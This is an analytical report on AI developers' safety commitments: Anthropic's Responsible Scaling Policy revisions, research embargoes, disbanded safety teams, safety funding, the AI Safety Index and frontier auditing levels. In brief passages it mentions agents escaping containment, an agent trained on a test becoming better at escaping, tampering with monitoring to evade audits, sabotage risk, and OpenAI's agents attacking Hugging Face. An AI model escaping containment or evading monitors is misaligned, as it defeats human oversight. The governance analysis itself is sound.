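The promise to pause had few of these supports. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level of danger. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also stated that dangerous models at other companies would not excuse dangerous models of its own. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

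*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic was a little softer in its public announcement, where it wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

Anthropic loosened the promise well before 2026. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Under a footnote still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level of danger before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first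 put its next level of security into effect, it narrowed the list of insiders that level had to stop.

Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delay only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, and only in two situations:

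- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its own risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has three close rivals, two careful and one careless. Neither situation applies, and the one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from its commitment to delay.

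The other leading developers had also made their promises more conditional.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk is "high" or lower | April 2025: safeguards are still required, but OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
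| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or take other steps, if a model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: whether it adopts the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that poses a "critical" risk, and don't release one that poses a "high" risk | By July 2026: weakened or dropped, according to the Future of Life Institute |

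OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's first promise was never absolute, since the company could take other steps instead of pausing.

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that all four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute and several of its reviewers have long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. But the texts of the frameworks support the institute's conclusion for at least the first three companies.

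A company can continue a practice after dropping its pledge to follow it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in his essay of 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the training delay described earlier. But without the pledge, a future chief executive who preferred not to delay would have much less to explain.

### Anthropic's explanation

In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that the earlier policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also said that the policy had shown that the stricter safeguards the company adopted in May 2025 were feasible at reasonable cost, and that it had encouraged other companies and governments to adopt similar frameworks. The evidence discussed earlier only partly supports this last claim.

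The policy had done less to create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a set threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

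Anthropic gave two further reasons for the change: governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

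Its central argument was that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

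The argument is plausible, but competition was already foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic had ruled out other companies' models as an excuse in its first policy. It later learned mainly that thresholds were harder to measure and governments slower to act than it had hoped.

Anthropic says its old policy made it work faster by requiring safeguards before it could launch models. Yet it has largely replaced the requirements for more dangerous future models with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it explicitly says are not hard commitments. According to the change log on its website (Anthropic, 2026), it had achieved two of these goals by April 2026: launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report. Both were probably much easier than meeting a security standard before a launch, so they are weak evidence of whether voluntary goals can produce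 the same effort.

### What the critics said

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, is the most detailed outside analysis. It was published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn public attention and shown that the company took the danger seriously. Releasing the model with a report admitting that the risk is too high would not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the new disclosures.

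Still, they came to view the update more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and the footnote about competitors already made the old promise conditional. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote when it became inconvenient, or drop it and explain why, and they prefer the last option.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing this penalty should make the company's risk assessments more honest, although it also removes the main consequence of an honest assessment. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but accepts that people could easily get the impression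 that the company was binding itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments. He credits the company for being open about it, because he thinks it is better to break a commitment officially now than silently later.

These arguments justify openness more than the new policy. Anthropic could have been equally honest while keeping a smaller binding promise, such as delaying any highly capable model by 60 days if it judged the risk unacceptable. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments it could have made with relatively little burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

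### Can the norm survive in law?

The laws that Anthropic's policy may have influenced preserve some of its norms better than others. One norm is that a developer should publish a safety framework. California's law on frameworks requires this of large developers, so it no longer depends on Anthropic's example.

The second norm is that a developer should stop when its safeguards aren't ready. California does not require a framework to include such a promise. A company that has made one can lawfully delete it if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

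The EU's Code of Practice preserves more of the second norm. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps such as withholding or withdrawing it. However, each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025. Legislators would also find it harder to argue for a stricter rule now, because opponents could point out that the company that pioneered the promise found it unworkable.

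### Research that companies hold back

A developer can also become less open without formally announcing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder to get approval to publish. One employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini compared badly with rivals and a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT. Google DeepMind said its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

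OpenAI faced a similar accusation about its economic research. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, and that some staff had left as a result. OpenAI replied that its research was rigorous and covered possible disruption as well as benefits.

Both reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and neither shows a general collapse in safety publishing. In the Future of Life Institute's count, for example, Google DeepMind's safety papers fell only slightly in 2025. But a count can't show which papers were missing, and papers that embarrass a company may be the most useful to outsiders.

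The harm from an embargo depends on what the paper contains. If a safety method stays useful for two years after its discovery, a six-month delay uses up a quarter of that time. But the same delay to a paper on making models more powerful might improve safety by slowing the spread of a dangerous capability. An evaluator should therefore ask whether a company has separate embargo rules for the two kinds of research.

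### When a safety team closes

A company can end safety work by closing the team that does it, even if the work never needed approval for publication. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a large share of computing power. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven people and was formed in September 2024. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation and said the members had moved to other teams to do similar work. The team's leader became the company's "chief futurist".

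A reorganisation can help if it places safety researchers alongside the people building a product, where they may find problems earlier than a separate team would. But they may also answer to a manager whose main concern is the launch date.

To judge whether a contribution has lasted, an evaluator should track the people, their duties and their authority. Suppose a company closes a team of ten, and eight of them continue the same research in other departments. The company has kept 80 percent of the team. But if the team's leader could delay a release and nobody in the new departments can, that authority is gone. A list of employees would show the departures but not the lost authority.

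### One-off grants and standing funds

Outside researchers face a similar problem when their money runs out. They can plan a career around a standing fund, but not around a one-off grant that pays for a single project. If a developer gives $10 million to be spent over five years, researchers get $2 million a year and then nothing. If it puts the same sum into an endowment that can safely pay out 4 percent a year, they get only $400,000 a year, but indefinitely. Spending the money sooner can still be the better choice, despite being less durable, because dangerous systems may arrive within a few years.

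| Source of money | Date announced | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, from four developers and several charitable donors | October 2023 | More than $10 million | New contributions once this is spent |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | A further round from OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation | October 2025 | $25 billion for health and AI resilience | The value of its stake in OpenAI, and its own timetable |
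| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million | A British government institute, which runs the fund |

OpenAI disbanded the team behind the Fast Grants five months after announcing them, which shows how quickly support inside a company can change. Its gift to the Alignment Project is better protected, and the fund has other donors, so it could continue if OpenAI never gave again. Google DeepMind's research fund gives money every year, so it is closer to a standing fund, but it too could end with one budget decision.

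The OpenAI Foundation's commitment is far larger than the others, but the foundation did not announce a deadline for spending all the money or how much would go to AI resilience. The foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held a stake in the company worth about $130 billion at the time of the announcement. A serious accident involving OpenAI's models could reduce the value of that stake just when money for resilience is most needed. A fund invested elsewhere would avoid this problem.

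### Is it a revision or a retreat?

Developers need to change their policies to fix bad ones. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a round of safety tests three days later than its policy allowed. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that the short interval had led its teams to rush. Anthropic could have learned the right lesson, since a thorough test twice a year may well find more than a hurried one every three months, though a critic could say that it lowered the standard after missing it.

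Four tests help to distinguish a revision from a retreat. The table applies them to version 3.0.

| Test | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Did it give notice before the change took effect? | It published the new policy on the day it took effect |
| Did it publish its reasons? | Yes, in detail, including what had failed |
| Did it put an equivalent safeguard in place? | Partly: it promised regular Risk Reports and kept its existing protections, but nothing new requires it to stop |
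| Did outsiders review the change? | Its policy requires board approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up, but no independent review |

The timing also matters because a company has the strongest motive to move a threshold when it is about to cross it. Anthropic said it wanted to change the policy before its models reached the higher levels. But they were already close to one threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that this ability was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required it to make a case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks after that statement, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

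On 10 February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, and its Risk Reports now cover the same subject, so the public may get much of the same information. But the old policy required the company to show that the risk was acceptable, while the new one lets it report a high risk and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

Version 3.0 therefore weakened the commitment to pause but improved disclosure. In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the outside checks a little by giving the Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. By July, Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy. Few outsiders can keep checking a document that changes this often, so advance notice becomes more important. A developer could promise to announce any weakening 90 days ahead and to publish an independent review of it before it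 takes effect. This would give employees, customers and legislators time to object.

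## How do published scorecards grade this work?

Several organisations publish scorecards that grade AI developers on safety indicators. The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its first edition came out in late 2024, and the fourth, from July 2026, was still the latest in early December. The index grades each company's safety practices as a whole, so intangible contributions make up only part of the grade.

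### How the index works

The July edition covers nine companies. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). The existential safety domain measures how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

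The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They used fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against each other, so all nine could have earned an A. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It set no weights for the indicators within a domain, and it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

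| Developer | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

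Grades run from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A. Scores appear to be rounded down to the nearest letter grade, which can make a tiny change look important. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025, and got a C+, which starts at 2.3. It then scored 2.28, which counts as a C. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, and either change could easily explain a fall of 0.03.

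Rounding scores to letter grades can also hide differences. Alibaba Cloud's letter grade is the same as Z.ai's in five domains and higher in the sixth, yet Z.ai's overall score is higher by 0.01.

### Where the intangible work appears

Two of the four existential safety indicators cover research, one for a company's own safety publications and one for its support of outside researchers. In information sharing, one indicator covers policy engagement and five cover voluntary commitments. If every indicator counted equally within its domain, each research indicator would make up a quarter of the domain's one-sixth share of the overall grade, or 1/24.

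| Intangible work | Indicators | Share of the overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | 1 of 4 in existential safety | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Support for outside research | 1 of 4 in existential safety | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Policy engagement | 1 of 10 in information sharing | 1/60 (1.7%) |
| Voluntary commitments | 5 of 10 in information sharing | 5/60 (8.3%) |
| Total | | 11/60 (18.3%) |

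Under these weights, a company that raised its research grade from an F to an A would gain about 0.17 points (4/24), roughly half the distance from one grade to the next. The same improvement in policy engagement would add only 0.07 points.

Reviewers can choose other weights, and they probably did for existential safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a D in that domain, while the rest received an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, they scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers, both of which are intangible contributions.

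Policy engagement seems to have mattered less. Reviewers criticised OpenAI's shifting positions on state laws and described Google DeepMind as "largely uncooperative on policy", but both companies got a B- for information sharing. Equal weights could produce that result, because a company with a B on nine indicators and an F on policy engagement would average 2.7, which is a B-.

The number of papers doesn't determine the grade either. Google DeepMind has 40 papers on the institute's list and OpenAI has 28, yet Google DeepMind has the lower existential safety grade. One possible reason is internal monitoring, another indicator in the same domain. OpenAI has described a system that reads everything its internal coding agents write, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it will add safeguards such as monitoring if it judges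 the risk from internal use unacceptable. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation because the reviewers' grades are confidential. The gap in scores may also be tiny, since a 1.30 earns a D+ and a 1.29 earns a D.

For intangible work, the indicators mostly record outputs. The reviewers' evidence sheet gives the number of papers each company published per year and a link to the list, but it doesn't show whether anyone used them. The five voluntary commitments are:

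- reporting to the G7 on safety practices
- signing the EU's Code of Practice
- signing the Seoul commitments
- answering the institute's own survey
- endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025

For the Seoul commitments, the sheet also records whether each company has published its safety framework. It contains little information on whether any of the five changed what a company did, and none on whether a company persuaded others to join. The index is therefore better at showing which companies take part in safety work than which have made a difference.

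### What the index cannot see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several of these limits. It relies mainly on public information, which the companies control, and must assume that their official reports are true. It can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It also warns that its method may undervalue what is hard to document, such as a company's safety culture.

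Reviewers have to decide how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to assess in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. As in the study of the White House commitments, a company can therefore get a low grade for bad conduct or just for disclosing little, and confidential work usually earns no credit.

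The grades also leave out events after the index's cut-off date. The reviewers graded OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic before it delayed training in the autumn. Anyone who used the index in December 2026 was relying on evidence at least six months old.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It also organised the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* presented the previous index alongside the results of its "Keep the Future Human" contest.

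The institute grades companies partly on whether they support its own campaign, because it includes the statement as an indicator. Z.ai's chief executive is the only one of the nine to have signed the statement. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of their leaders did. A company that openly disagrees with a ban loses marks on this indicator even if it is completely honest about its reasons.

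The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, but some have strong public positions. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger, a computer scientist, calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in comments the institute published. These views don't make the grades wrong. If a reviewer marked every company half a point too low, their order would stay the same, but it could change if the companies differed on an issue the reviewer cares about, such as a promise to pause. Sceptics can use the published evidence to regrade the companies.

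### Other scorecards

On his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman assesses in technical detail how leading companies try to avert catastrophic risks. He last updated it in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. SaferAI, whose researchers scored the twelve safety frameworks discussed earlier, also publishes ratings of such frameworks and updated those ratings in July 2026.

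The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power and monitoring after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian press report. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

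Exame points out that the 2025 edition added new indicators and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The fall in the average therefore doesn't show that every company became more secretive. For example, if ten companies average 58 points and three new ones score 14 each, the average drops to about 48 without any company changing.

| Scorecard | What it can show about intangible work | What it misses |
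|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Whether a company publishes research, funds outsiders and supports regulation | Who used the research, and anything undisclosed |
| AI Lab Watch | Which safety papers a company published, and how its practices compare in technical detail | Anything after September 2025 |
| SaferAI ratings | How specific a company's written promises are | Whether the company keeps them, and whether rivals copied them |
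| Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much information a company gives outsiders | Whether the practices it discloses are any good |

Some of these scorecards share material, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scorecards would be. The AI Safety Index uses AI Lab Watch's list of papers and SaferAI's framework indicators and evidence. If AI Lab Watch's list omits an important paper, both AI Lab Watch and the Index will miss it.

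### What an auditor inside could add

All four scorecards depend heavily on what companies disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential information as well. It sets out four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 essay on cooperation, now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits.

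| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; decision records, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples examined; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
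| 3. High | Several years; all models, staff and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

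Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In January 2026 they considered the fourth level infeasible but thought it might be ready by late 2027 with enough investment. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies and would gain from demand for audits.

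The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's statements. At the first, the auditor accepts most of them without checking. At the second, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and compares its policies with records of staff decisions.

With second-level access, an auditor could answer some questions about inputs that outsiders can't. For example, an auditor with OpenAI's computing records could have checked how much computing power its Superalignment team received. The auditor might also learn of private contributions, such as a warning to a rival, from interviews and incident records, and could confirm them without publishing the details.

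Even a fourth-level audit of developer A wouldn't show why developer B copied A's safety test, because B holds that evidence. If B also had an auditor, the auditor could ask which outside work had prompted each change in B's safety practices and publish a short answer, such as "B adopted this test after reading A's paper", without releasing B's internal messages. The proposal doesn't include this question, but adding it to a second-level audit would take little extra work.

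The assurance levels also help to interpret the promises made in late 2026. Judging by the summary in Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a company could apparently meet the accord's requirement for an outside assessment with either a three-week test or a six-month examination of its records. Apollo Research's planned four months at OpenAI are long enough for the second level, but whether the assessment reaches that level also depends on what Apollo's staff can see.

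The Future of Life Institute found that outside testing was less independent because developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid the testers. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to have money from another source at the third level, but not at the first two.

### An assessment sheet for one contribution

Scorecards grade whole companies, so a funder or legislator interested in one piece of work needs a different tool. The sheet below combines the methods for tracing a contribution to a developer and judging whether it lasts. In this hypothetical case, developer A releases a free test in January that checks whether AI agents will break out of the computer systems meant to contain them, and an evaluator fills in the sheet a year later.

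| Entry | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A wanted five named rivals to run the test before every release within a year; two do | High: A published the target at launch |
| Who changed what | B and C have run the test before every release since April; B delayed a model by three weeks to fix a flaw it revealed; D ran the test once | High: B and C publish their results, and an auditor confirmed B's delay |
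| Evidence for cause | B's release checklist names A's test, and its staff say they had nothing similar; C cites A's paper | 80% that A caused B's change; 40% for C |
| Rival explanations | A large customer asked C for such a test in February; a government institute was about nine months from releasing its own | Moderate: the customer confirmed its request, but the institute's schedule could have slipped |
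| Side effects | One research group trained an agent on the published tasks, and it became better at escaping | Moderate: the group reported this, but others may have done the same in secret |
| Durability | Anyone may keep using the test, but A employs both of its maintainers, and new models will probably outgrow it within 18 months | Moderate: based on how quickly earlier tests became too easy |

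The evaluator leaves out D because it ran the test only once. Adding the probabilities that A influenced B and C gives an expected 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 rivals, compared with three if every adopter were counted. If the government institute's test would have persuaded the same companies nine months later, A's expected credit is 1.2 × 9 = 10.8 months of extra testing at one company.

The best evidence that the risk fell is that B fixed its flaw before release. But the agent that learned to escape may have increased the risk, and the evaluator has no common unit for comparing the two effects. The evaluator should therefore record on the sheet that the work probably reduced risk overall, but that this is uncertain.

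Each finding has its own confidence rating because the evidence varies widely. The evaluator is nearly certain that C runs the test, but thinks it only more likely than not that C would have done so without A. A single rating of "moderate" would hide this difference. If an entry has no evidence, the evaluator should write "unknown" instead of giving a low mark, so readers don't mistake missing information for failure.

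### Should the entries become one grade?

The case for a single grade is mostly practical. An investor comparing nine companies may not read nine long reports, and a newspaper can print a grade in a headline. An overall grade also makes it harder for a company to advertise its best entry and ignore the rest. Combining the entries forces the evaluator to say how much each one matters.

Adding marks lets a high mark in one entry make up for failure in another, even when that makes no sense. Suppose the evaluator marks each entry out of four and gives A's test 2 for its objective, 3 for evidence of cause, 1 for side effects and 1 for durability, a total of 7. Another developer publishes a paper that nobody reads. It gets 0 for its objective and 0 for evidence of cause, but 4 for side effects, since it had none, and 4 for durability, since it will stay online indefinitely. Its total is 8, one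 more than the test that led B to fix a dangerous flaw.

Different weights would correct this example, but not every entry should be added to the score. If A caused none of the change, its contribution is zero, however large and lasting the change is. The evaluator should therefore multiply the value of the change by the share A caused, as in the estimate of 11 months. Confidence shouldn't earn marks, because a failure the evaluator is sure about would then score higher than one the evaluator is unsure about.

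For a single contribution, it is better to publish the entries and add a verdict for a particular decision than to publish one grade, because different decisions can need different advice. The verdict on A's test might be that a funder should pay for an independent maintainer, while a legislator should wait for the government institute's version before requiring any test by law.

An overall grade is more justified in a whole-company scorecard, because its readers often have to choose between companies. A scorecard that gives one should also show whether the ranking depends on the weights. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic leads five domains and OpenAI leads risk assessment by less than half a point. OpenAI would rank first only if risk assessment carried more than half of the total weight, assuming the other five domains were weighted equally. Anthropic's lead is therefore fairly secure,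 while a small change in the weights could reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But most of Anthropic's lead comes from practices within the company, so it isn't good evidence that Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to make other developers safer.
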